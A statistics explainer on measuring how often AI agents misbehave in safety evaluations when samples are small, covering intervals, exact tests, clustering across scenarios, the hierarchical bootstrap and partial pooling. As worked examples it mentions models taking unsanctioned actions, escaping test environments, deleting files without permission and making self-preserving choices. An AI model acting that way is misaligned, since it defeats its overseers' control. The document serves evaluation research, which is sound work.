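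The sample size needed for the normal approximation depends especially on how rare the event is. For 50 events in 500 episodes, the normal interval is 7.4% to 12.6% and Wilson's is 7.7% to 12.9%, so either is adequate. For 1 event in 500, the normal interval is −0.2% to 0.6% and Wilson's is 0.04% to 1.1%. A few hundred episodes are enough for the approximation when the rate is moderate, but not when it is based on a handful of events. Wilson's method works in both cases and takes no more effort, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a single rate.

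### Comparing two models on three episodes each

Comparing two models is harder because both rates are uncertain. Suppose two models have the same true rate of 50% and each goes through three episodes. Their observed rates will match only 31% of the time, and 22% of the time one model will look worse than the other by at least 67 percentage points.

The usual test for such small counts is *Fisher's exact test*. It takes the total number of events as given and calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally prone to them. If one model has events in 3 of 3 episodes and the other in 0 of 3, the three events could be distributed among the six episodes in 20 equally likely ways. One of these puts all three events in the first model's episodes and another puts all three in the second's, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

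With three episodes per model, the most extreme possible result is 3 of 3 against 0 of 3. Its p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so Fisher's test can never find a significant difference at the 0.05 level with groups of that size. Equal groups need at least four episodes each to reach significance, and 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 has a p-value of 2/70, or 0.03. With one exception the difference is no longer significant, since 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 gives 0.14. With five per group, the difference can still be significant with one exception, as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 gives 0.048.

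However, Fisher's test is conservative. If both models have a true rate of 50%, they split 3 to 0 in either direction only 3.1% of the time. Fisher's p-value is higher because it is calculated only from cases with exactly three events in total. Barnard's test, which doesn't fix the total, gives 0.031 for the same result, which is below 0.05.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. If every rate is equally likely beforehand for each model, a 3 to 0 split gives a 98.6% probability that the first model's true rate is higher, and a 95% interval of 7 to 94 points for the difference. The three methods disagree about whether the result passes a conventional threshold, and none of them can determine the size of the difference. A 3 to 0 split is therefore a good reason to run more episodes before claiming how much worse one model is.

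Measuring the difference as a ratio does not help. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an *odds ratio* divides the first model's odds by the second's. When Bowyer and colleagues used Fisher's test to calculate intervals for odds ratios, 43.5% of the intervals were infinitely wide with three items per model, and 17% still were with ten. An interval is infinitely wide whenever the first model shows the event every time or the second never does, because the data are then compatible with an arbitrarily large ratio.

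Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1 in each scenario of the invented table. If the two models were equally prone to the behaviour, the splits observed in scenarios X and Y would each be the most likely split of those events.

### Why significant results from small groups exaggerate

Some comparisons of tiny groups reach significance, but only when the observed difference is very large, and much of that difference is usually due to chance. Readers may find such a result more impressive because the test was weak, but *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes this reasoning as a fallacy.

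Suppose two models misbehave in 60% and 40% of episodes, and evaluators run four episodes of each. The only significant result under Fisher's test is 4 of 4 against 0 of 4, a difference of 100 points. The true difference is 20 points, so every significant result exaggerates it fivefold. The evaluators will get such a result less than 2% of the time, and in about one in 27 of those results, the better model will be the one that appears to misbehave every time. If the true rates were 55% and 45%, significant results would exaggerate the difference tenfold, and one in six would point in the wrong direction.

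Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant result in the wrong direction a *Type S* error, for sign, and a significant result that overestimates the effect a *Type M* error, for magnitude. A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real difference. As power falls, both errors become more likely or more severe. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applied this point to language technology research and found that most studies based on human ratings used too few items or raters to detect small effects.

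Part of the exaggeration arises because the Type M error is usually calculated by ignoring the direction of each observed difference. Noise alone makes that average larger than the true difference. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives an example with 10% power in which significant results exaggerate the true difference about 3.5 times, while the same calculation over all results gives 1.4. In the four-episode example, the true difference is 20 points, and the average over all results, ignoring direction, is 32. Selecting only significant results raises that average to 100.

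The calculation also requires the true difference, which real evaluators don't know. Gelman and Carlin consider finding a plausible value the biggest difficulty with their method. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) objects that an observed value can be called exaggerated only relative to a value already known on good evidence. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman now considers these calculations mainly rhetorical and wouldn't use them in practice.

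These objections weaken any attempt to correct a particular result by dividing it by an exaggeration ratio, but they don't affect the argument about tiny groups, which doesn't depend on an estimate of the true difference. If only a 100-point difference can be significant, any significant result will overstate a true difference smaller than that. The same will happen if evaluators ignore p-values and report the most striking of many small cells.

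### When the event never happened

Safety evaluations often end with no events at all. The question is then how high the true rate could be. A model with true rate *p* gets through *n* independent episodes without the event with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives an exact upper bound with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

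| Episodes without the event | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Below about 30 episodes the rule is a poor approximation, though it always errs towards caution. For three episodes it gives an upper bound of 100%, which excludes nothing, while the exact bound is 63%. (The Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 of 3 reaches 71% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas this bound puts the whole 5% at the top.)

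The bound also depends on which models' episodes evaluators count. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no unsanctioned actions in 44 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the bound would be 6.6% for that particular mix of models. An equal split would have given each model about nine episodes, and the bound for one model with no unsanctioned actions in nine episodes is 28%.

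A bound of this kind covers only the event that evaluators looked for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) concerns the probability of types of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode will show a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of episodes. If 30 episodes have produced six different failures once each, the estimate is 6/30, or 20%. Testers who keep finding new failures should therefore expect more, even if no failure has recurred.

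### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

If an event never occurs in testing, it takes about 3,000 episodes to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. Public models answer billions of queries a day, so even a one-in-a-million failure would happen often.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it will show the behaviour, rather than recording whether it produced the behaviour once. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 would usually count as safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001. The highest values in the test indicate how high the values will be for the worst queries in a larger set.

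To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, extreme-value theory (the mathematics of maximums) suggests that for large *n*

log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*. In practice this means that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then about 1 in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

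*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tests a method that uses a small sample of queries to forecast risk over a much larger number. The researchers tested it on automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast power-seeking and self-preserving choices in multiple-choice questions, varying the instructions that set up the model as, for instance, a sales or medical assistant. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate.

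A tenfold error is large for a safety decision. When forecasting the worst query for misuse, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time. The researchers tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries, but a determined attacker would try to send different ones. For most experiments, they also calculated the probability of one specific output directly from the model, which takes much less compute than sampling. Doing the same for an agent would require many full episodes of each scenario, so the method can't produce a forecast from three episodes.

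A single attempt can also miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling reveals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to 63.9%, and the ranking of the two models changed as the number of samples grew.

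An automatic judge labelled those responses, and with 10,000 tries even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The actual judge probably made fewer such errors, because it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. However, it may make different errors on different models' answers.

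Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal activity so that harmful outputs become common. They then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an output that the altered model produces 100 times as often counts for one hundredth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) also make failures more common and extrapolate back, estimating rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled outputs and a less intensive scan of unlabelled ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more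 of the sampling to partial responses that seem likely to lead to the event.

All of these methods get more from each sample by using information that a simple count of events discards. The two that make failures more common need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities, which an outside evaluator testing a hosted agent may not have.

### What a single episode can establish

One confirmed episode is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible under the tested conditions, as in AISI's exercise. If a developer argues that a model can't escape its test environment, a single escape refutes the argument, and 500 further episodes without one wouldn't make the argument sound again. Jones and colleagues describe standard safety tests as successfully flagging a risk if any output shows the behaviour.

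Such a claim depends on the quality of the evidence about that one episode. Evaluators need to read the transcript, check that the scorer judged the episode correctly, and rule out a faulty set-up. Reading the episode carefully is more useful here than adding more episodes.

The same episode provides almost no information about how often the event occurs. If evaluators planned one episode and the event occurred, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. If they ran an unknown number and published only the one in which something happened, even the lower limit is no longer valid, because the event could have occurred once in ten episodes or once in ten thousand.

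The claim that a behaviour is possible can also be too weak. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of outputs, so a long enough search will find nearly anything. Jones and colleagues note that searches for a bad behaviour can find examples too rare ever to arise in practice. A behaviour that appears once in three ordinary episodes is much more worrying than one that appears once in 10,000, though both are possible. A report of a single event should therefore include the number of episodes run.

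Small samples can also refute a precise claim about frequency. Suppose a developer states that a model deletes files without permission in fewer than 1% of episodes, but the model does so in two of three. If the claim were true, this would happen in at most about one in 3,400 three-episode tests. Even a single deletion in three episodes would have at most a 3% chance of occurring. Three episodes can therefore provide strong evidence that a rate isn't tiny, though the rate could still be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. This reasoning holds only if nobody picked the cell after seeing the results.

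A small test can provide much stronger evidence of a problem than of its absence. Three episodes without the event are almost certain if the rate is 1%, but they are also quite likely (51%) if it is 20%.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Evaluators can calculate in advance how many episodes they need to tell two rates apart. Miller gives a formula for this. For independent episodes of two models in one scenario it becomes

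*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²,

where *n* is the number of episodes per model. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

For true rates of 10% and 30%, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and the squared difference is 0.04. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.30/0.04, or about 59, so evaluators need roughly 60 episodes of each model to tell the two rates apart. The formula relies on the normal approximation, and Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, would need about 70. A threefold difference in misbehaviour is large by most standards, but reliably detecting it takes about twenty times as many episodes as a cell of three contains.

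Smaller differences take far more episodes to detect. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 episodes per model, and telling 1% from 3%, the same threefold ratio as before, takes about 765. In Miller's example, two models' average scores differ by three points. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions under his assumptions about how much scores vary between questions.

The rates in the formula are guesses, because evaluators rarely know them before the test. Three episodes per model are too few to estimate them well. A result of 0 of 3 against 2 of 3 suggests a gap of 67 points, and evaluators who planned around it would run far too few episodes to detect a true gap of 20 points. A better starting point is the smallest difference that would change a decision. The figure of 60 also assumes that every episode is independent evidence for the claim, but repeated runs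 of one scenario may not be.

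## Do repeated episodes of one scenario count as separate evidence?

If all 60 episodes for each model come from one scenario, they can distinguish a 10% rate from a 30% rate only in that scenario. The repeats add little evidence about scenarios in general.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, using agents that operate software by tapping, clicking and typing. OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, starts each task from the same state every time. The researchers recorded successful episodes by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a script that repeats the same actions whatever the screen shows. The script completed 71.1% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for Claude. On the researchers' own benchmark, DigiWorld, where the data, appearance and starting screen vary, the script completed 6.9% and Claude 45.7%. Such a script could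 pass one OSWorld task a thousand times, and those passes would be no evidence that it could complete a different task.

### What a hundred episodes from five scenarios are worth

Suppose evaluators run a model through 20 episodes of each of five scenarios to estimate its average rate of unsanctioned actions across all scenarios of that kind. Each scenario has its own probability of an unsanctioned action. If the first few episodes of a scenario all contain one, the next probably will too, so results from the same scenario resemble each other more than results from different scenarios. Statisticians call each group of related results a *cluster*.

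The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between two episodes of the same scenario when the scenario is drawn at random from many. It is 0 if the action is equally likely in every scenario, and 1 if the action always occurs in some scenarios and never in the others. If the action had a probability of 15% in half the scenarios and 85% in the other half, ρ would be about 0.5. Milletarì and Kundu show that sharing one scenario's probability is enough to make episodes correlated, even if they don't influence one another.

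The cost of this correlation follows from the variance of a sum. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, and suppose there are *m* episodes in each of *K* scenarios. Within one scenario there are *m* results with variance σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different results, each with covariance ρσ². The variance of the scenario's total is therefore

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

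If the scenarios are independent draws, the variances of their totals add up. Dividing the grand total by *Km* then gives

variance of the overall average = σ²/(*Km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the *Km* episodes were independent, the variance would be σ²/(*Km*). Clustering multiplies this variance by the term in square brackets, called the *design effect*. The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the design effect.

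With 20 episodes per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 100 episodes therefore carry as much information about scenarios in general as 9.5 independent ones. If the overall rate is 50%, its standard error is 16 percentage points instead of 5. Running 200 episodes in each scenario, or 1,000 in all, would raise the effective sample size only to 9.95. With the number of scenarios fixed at *K*, the effective sample size cannot exceed *K*/ρ, or 10 here.

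A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate. DeepSWE-preview, run with the nano-agent scaffold, solved 31.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points across ten runs. If every task had the same 31.4% probability of being solved, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. The square of 1.0/2.1 is about 0.23, so chance within tasks accounts for about 23% of the variance of a single result. Differences between tasks account for the other 77%, so ρ is about 0.77. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym (23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points) gives 0.46. Both estimates are imprecise because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

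### When repeats count in full

If a claim covers only the five tested scenarios, as with benchmark accuracy, each repeated episode counts fully as separate evidence, as long as nothing carries over from one episode to the next. A company can limit its claim this way if it tests every new version of its agent on the same five workflows and uses the agent only for those.

The textbook standard error is then too large, because it treats differences between scenarios as chance variation. Milletarì and Kundu show this by simulating 20 episodes of each of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48.25%, and its standard error depends on what the average is meant to estimate.

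| Treatment of the 400 episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| As repeats of these 20 tasks only | 2.0 |
| As 400 independent results | 2.5 |
| As 20 tasks that represent many others | 7.3 |

The middle figure overstates the uncertainty about these 20 tasks and understates the uncertainty about tasks in general by a factor of almost three.

Even a score on fixed tasks can be noisy when each task has only a few episodes. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, tested software that lets language models control robots. In simulation, they ran 50 episodes of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on each of 54 task variants. The 2,700 episodes gave a score of 34.59 on a scale from 0 to 100 that includes partial credit. The researchers then drew six episodes at random from each variant, recalculated the score, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle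 95% of the scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six recorded episodes of each variant would have given a score of 36.55. Every sample included all 54 variants, so the spread comes entirely from which episodes were drawn. A claim about new tasks would be even less certain.

This spread makes one of their main results look uncertain. With six episodes per task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 31.39, ahead of another team's published score of 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra with different control software. The 2.4-point lead is smaller than the distance from the middle of the range to either end. The two tests aren't fully comparable, since the 50-episode test gave the model depth measurements it didn't have in the main comparison. But six episodes per task are probably too few to establish a lead of that size.

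Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each agent would need to run their 500 tasks to detect a given improvement. At the typical spread they observed, detecting a two-point improvement 80% of the time takes about nine full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 episodes. These figures account for random variation in results on the same 500 tasks, but not for variation due to which tasks were chosen.

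### New scenarios or more repeats

To decide where further episodes would help most, evaluators can split the variance into two parts. Let τ² be the variance of the true probabilities between scenarios, and *q* the average variance of results within a scenario. Together they make up σ², and ρ is τ²/(τ² + *q*). Milletarì and Kundu derive

variance of the overall average = τ²/*K* + *q*/(*Km*).

This is the design-effect formula in another form. More repeats reduce only the within-scenario part, *q*/(*Km*), while more scenarios reduce both parts. The following standard errors assume an overall rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.5, so τ² and *q* are both 0.125.

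| Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Episodes in all | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |

Doubling the repeats in five scenarios adds 100 episodes and lowers the standard error by only 0.2 points, while spreading the original 100 episodes over 20 scenarios nearly halves the standard error.

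If episodes were the only cost, one episode in each of as many scenarios as possible would be best for a claim about scenarios in general. But someone has to write each scenario, build its environment and check its scoring. If a new scenario costs as much as *c* episodes, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

*m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ).

When a scenario uses as much of the budget as 25 episodes, the best number of repeats is 5 if ρ is 0.5 and 15 if ρ is 0.1. Estimating ρ also requires some repeats, because one episode per scenario isn't enough to separate the two parts of the variance.

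The first few repeats reduce the variance most. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so ρ is one third. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

### Clustered standard errors

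Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, and real clusters differ in size. Miller therefore recommends *clustered standard errors*, which evaluators compute directly from the results. They take each result's deviation from the overall average and add up the deviations within each cluster. They then square each cluster's sum, add the squares, and divide by the square of the total number of results, *n*. If *s*<sub>ic</sub> is result *i* in cluster *c* and *s̄* is the overall average, then

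SE² = (1/*n*²) × Σ<sub>c</sub> (Σ<sub>i</sub> (*s*<sub>ic</sub> − *s̄*))².

The calculation adds up each cluster's deviations from the average before squaring the total, so the deviations accumulate when the results all lie on the same side of the average and mostly cancel when the results are unrelated.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each of 250 maths problems in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the clustered standard error divided by the ordinary one, and dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions.

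| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Clustering therefore has a large effect on DROP but little on RACE-H, partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. Results also seem to be less alike within RACE-H's passages. If the clusters were of equal size, the ratios would imply within-passage correlations of about 0.54 for DROP and 0.09 for RACE-H.

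Repeated prompts can have an even larger effect. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four models to fill in mental health questionnaires as simulated patients. The study used 120 demographic profiles, each described in two ways, and each model answered every version 30 times, giving 28,800 responses. Keough analysed the average of each set of 30, because treating all the responses as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. Thirty repeats alone can explain a factor of at most 5.5 (the square root of 30), so where the factor was higher, responses must also have resembled one another across sets.

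The right cluster is sometimes larger than a scenario. Ten scenarios that reword one idea may have nearly the same probability, and a researcher making a claim about other ideas should then treat all ten as one cluster. To make a claim about language models in general, Keough would have to treat each model as a cluster. That would leave four clusters, which Keough considers too few for a trustworthy interval in some of the comparisons. For those comparisons, the paper reports a separate estimate for each model.

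Four clusters are too few because the clustered standard error is itself estimated from one sum per cluster. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages follow a bell curve, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side of the average contains the true value about 93% of the time with 20 clusters. Coverage falls to 85% with five clusters and 60% with two, no matter how many repeats each cluster contains.

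Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the standard error by √(*K*/(*K* − 1)) and replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the *t* distribution, which allows for a poorly estimated standard error. The number is 2.78 for five clusters and 12.7 for two. The correction restores 95% coverage if the cluster averages follow a bell curve, which they don't when rates are near 0% or 100%. If no episode in any scenario contains the event, the clustered standard error is zero, so multiplying it can't widen the interval.

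Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data. For each simulated test, they drew an overall success rate and a value that controls how much clusters differ, then drew each cluster's success rate and results. In small samples, normal-approximation intervals had incorrect coverage with both ordinary and clustered standard errors. The researchers prefer Bayesian models that represent the clusters explicitly.

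### The hierarchical bootstrap

DigiWorld has more than one level of clustering. Its 15 simulated phone apps contain 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario can run in many configurations, which differ in the details of the task, the data stored in the app, its visual theme and the starting screen. An ordinary bootstrap that resamples only episodes keeps the same scenarios and configurations every time. D'Oro and colleagues instead use a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples at each level:

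1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as the app has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn scenario, resample the task details, stored data, themes and starting screens separately.
3. Within each resulting configuration, resample the episodes.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps with equal weight.
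5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The researchers chose the 15 apps deliberately, so they don't resample them. Their interval therefore applies to new scenarios in these apps, but not to new apps.

A test of the method used simulated data with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three episodes per configuration. The amount of variation at each level was based on DigiWorld results. The 95% intervals from resampling only episodes contained the true average 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%. The poor result from resampling only episodes is expected, because true success rates within an app had a standard deviation of about 25 points between scenarios. The choice of 120 scenarios therefore contributes about 2.3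 points to the standard error of the average, while chance across the nearly 10,000 episodes contributes only about 0.4.

The full method can also make intervals too wide. In another simulation, where scenarios differed much less, its intervals contained the true value every time. A scenario's observed rate already includes some random variation from its episodes, so resampling both scenarios and episodes counts part of that variation twice. With very few scenarios, the intervals are too narrow instead. If an app has only one scenario, every resample draws that scenario, so the interval includes no uncertainty about which scenario was chosen.

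When D'Oro and colleagues compared real models, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. Ordinary normal intervals would have separated Claude from Gemini in three apps where the hierarchical intervals did not. The researchers estimate that the wider intervals would reduce the expected loss due to choosing the wrong model from 9.8% to 6.0%. This estimate counts no loss for leaving a comparison undecided, although a company that needs one of the two models still has to choose.

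### Running both models on the same scenarios

Differences between scenarios are less of a problem when comparing models tested on the same scenarios. Suppose models E and F each run 200 episodes in each of five invented scenarios, with these success rates.

| Scenario | Model E | Model F | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 65% | 15 |
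| 4 | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 10 |

When both models run on the same five scenarios, evaluators can use *pairing*, which means calculating the difference within each scenario and analysing the five differences. Their average is 10 points with a standard error of 1.6 points, and a *t* test gives a p-value of 0.003. Pairing works because a scenario that is hard for both models lowers both rates and hardly affects the difference. If the same rates had come from a different set of scenarios for each model, the standard error would be about 20 points, and Model F might have had easier scenarios. Evaluators should pair the averages for each scenario rather than individual episodes, since Model E's third episode does not correspond to Model F's third.

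The gain depends on how far the models agree about which scenarios are hard. Let *r* be the correlation between their true probabilities across scenarios, and suppose both models have the same τ² and *q*. Then

variance of the average difference = [2τ²(1 − *r*) + 2*q*/*m*]/*K*.

Testing the models on separate sets of scenarios has the same effect as setting *r* to zero. In an example by Miller with a correlation of 0.5 and no chance variation within questions, pairing reduces the variance by a third without requiring extra questions. If one model tends to do well on the scenarios where the other does badly, *r* is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models.

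Pairing also makes repeats more useful, because chance variation within scenarios becomes a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. With 20 scenarios, τ² and *q* both at 0.125, and *r* at 0.8, increasing the episodes per scenario from 5 to 20 reduces the standard error from 12.2 to 11.5 points without pairing, and from 7.1 to 5.6 points with it.

Repeats can't remove the uncertainty about how the gap varies between scenarios. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, no number of answers could bring it below about 6.6. A similar limit applies to the 36 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues would need to detect a one-point improvement. If both agents varied between tasks as much as DeepSWE-preview seems to, with an *r* of 0.8, even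 unlimited runs on those 500 tasks couldn't reliably detect a difference below about three points across tasks of that kind in general.

Pairing can't make up for having very few scenarios either. In the invented table from the first section, Model B's rate of unsanctioned actions is 16.7 points higher than Model A's in both scenario X and scenario Y. With such small counts, the two differences happen to be identical, so the standard error calculated from them is zero, as though the gap were the same in every possible scenario. Even a test that uses only the direction of each difference needs at least six scenarios, all favouring the same model, to give a p-value below 0.05, however many episodes each scenario has.

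## How can small groups be combined without adding up their counts?

Evaluators who can't run more scenarios or episodes can still improve the estimate for a small cell with *partial pooling*, which estimates each cell's rate partly from its own episodes and partly from the group average. Stratified and Mantel-Haenszel estimates use each cell's observed rate unchanged, so 0 of 3 enters the average as 0%.

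### What each option assumes

Suppose a model goes through three episodes in each of 20 invented scenarios and takes an unsanctioned action in 12 of the 60 episodes, or 20%. It does so in 2 of 3 episodes in one scenario and in 0 of 3 in another.

| Option | Assumption about the scenarios' true rates | Estimate for 2 of 3 | Estimate for 0 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every scenario separate | One scenario's rate gives no information about another's | 67% | 0% |
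| Pool completely | Every scenario has the same rate | 20% | 20% |
| Pool partially | The rates differ but lie around a common average | 31% | 15% |

Keeping the scenarios separate allows their true rates to differ by any amount, while complete pooling assumes they are all the same. Both assumptions are hard to believe here. After seeing a rate of 20% across the whole set, few people would conclude from three episodes that a scenario's true rate is 67%, but few would ignore those episodes either.

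### Partial pooling with a fixed prior

The partially pooled figures in the table come from combining each scenario's results with a Bayesian prior. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(2, 8) has a mean of 20%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 3% and 48%.

If the event then occurs in *c* of *n* episodes, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *c*, *b* + *n* − *c*), with mean

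(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

For 2 of 3 this gives (2 + 2)/(10 + 3), or 31%. For 0 of 3 it gives 2/13, or 15%. The prior has the same effect as ten earlier episodes in which the event occurred twice.

The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the cell's observed rate and the prior mean. The observed rate gets the weight

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *a* + *b*),

which is 3/13, or 23%, for a cell of three. With 30 episodes the weight rises to 75%, so 20 of 30 becomes 55%. Large cells therefore keep most of their own result, and small cells move most of the way to the average.

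The Bayesian 95% intervals are 10% to 57% for 2 of 3 and 2% to 38% for 0 of 3. Both are narrower than the Wilson intervals for the same counts (21% to 94% and 0% to 56%). They are narrower because of the prior, so the added precision is only as reliable as the prior.

### Estimating the prior from the groups

A *hierarchical model* estimates the prior from the groups' own data. Some groups will have more events than others by chance, even if they all have the same true rate. If the counts vary more than chance would explain, the true rates probably differ.

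In the invented set, 11 scenarios had no event, six had one and three had two. A simple version of the calculation has four steps:

1. The average rate is 12/60, or 20%.
2. If every scenario had that rate, the counts would have a variance of 3 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.48.
3. The variance of the 20 observed counts is 0.568, which is 1.18 times as large.
4. Under a Beta prior, this ratio should be about 1 + (*n* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Solving for *a* + *b* gives about 10, and with a mean of 20% the prior is roughly Beta(2, 8).

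The expression in the fourth step is the design effect from the previous section, with an intraclass correlation ρ of 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Partial pooling therefore changes estimates little when scenarios differ greatly. For the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the rough estimates of ρ were 0.46 and 0.77. At those values, the prior is worth about one episode or less, and the estimate for a cell of three episodes gives 72% to 91% of the weight to the cell's own result.

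A full hierarchical model also puts a prior on *a* and *b*. It then averages over their possible values instead of choosing one for each, giving more weight to values that fit the data better.

### A logistic model for several models and scenarios

With more than one AI model, the estimate for a cell can draw on the same model's results elsewhere and on other models' results in the same scenario. Evaluators usually do this with logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds so that every predicted rate stays between 0 and 1. If *p*<sub>ms</sub> is the probability of the event for model *m* in scenario *s*, then

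log(*p*<sub>ms</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>ms</sub>)) = α + β<sub>m</sub> + γ<sub>s</sub> + δ<sub>ms</sub>.

- α is the baseline, the log-odds for a reference model in an average scenario.
- β<sub>m</sub> measures how much more or less prone model *m* is to the event than the reference model.
- γ<sub>s</sub> measures how strongly scenario *s* provokes the event in all the models.
- δ<sub>ms</sub> is the interaction. It measures how far model *m* departs, in scenario *s*, from what its general tendency and the scenario would predict together.

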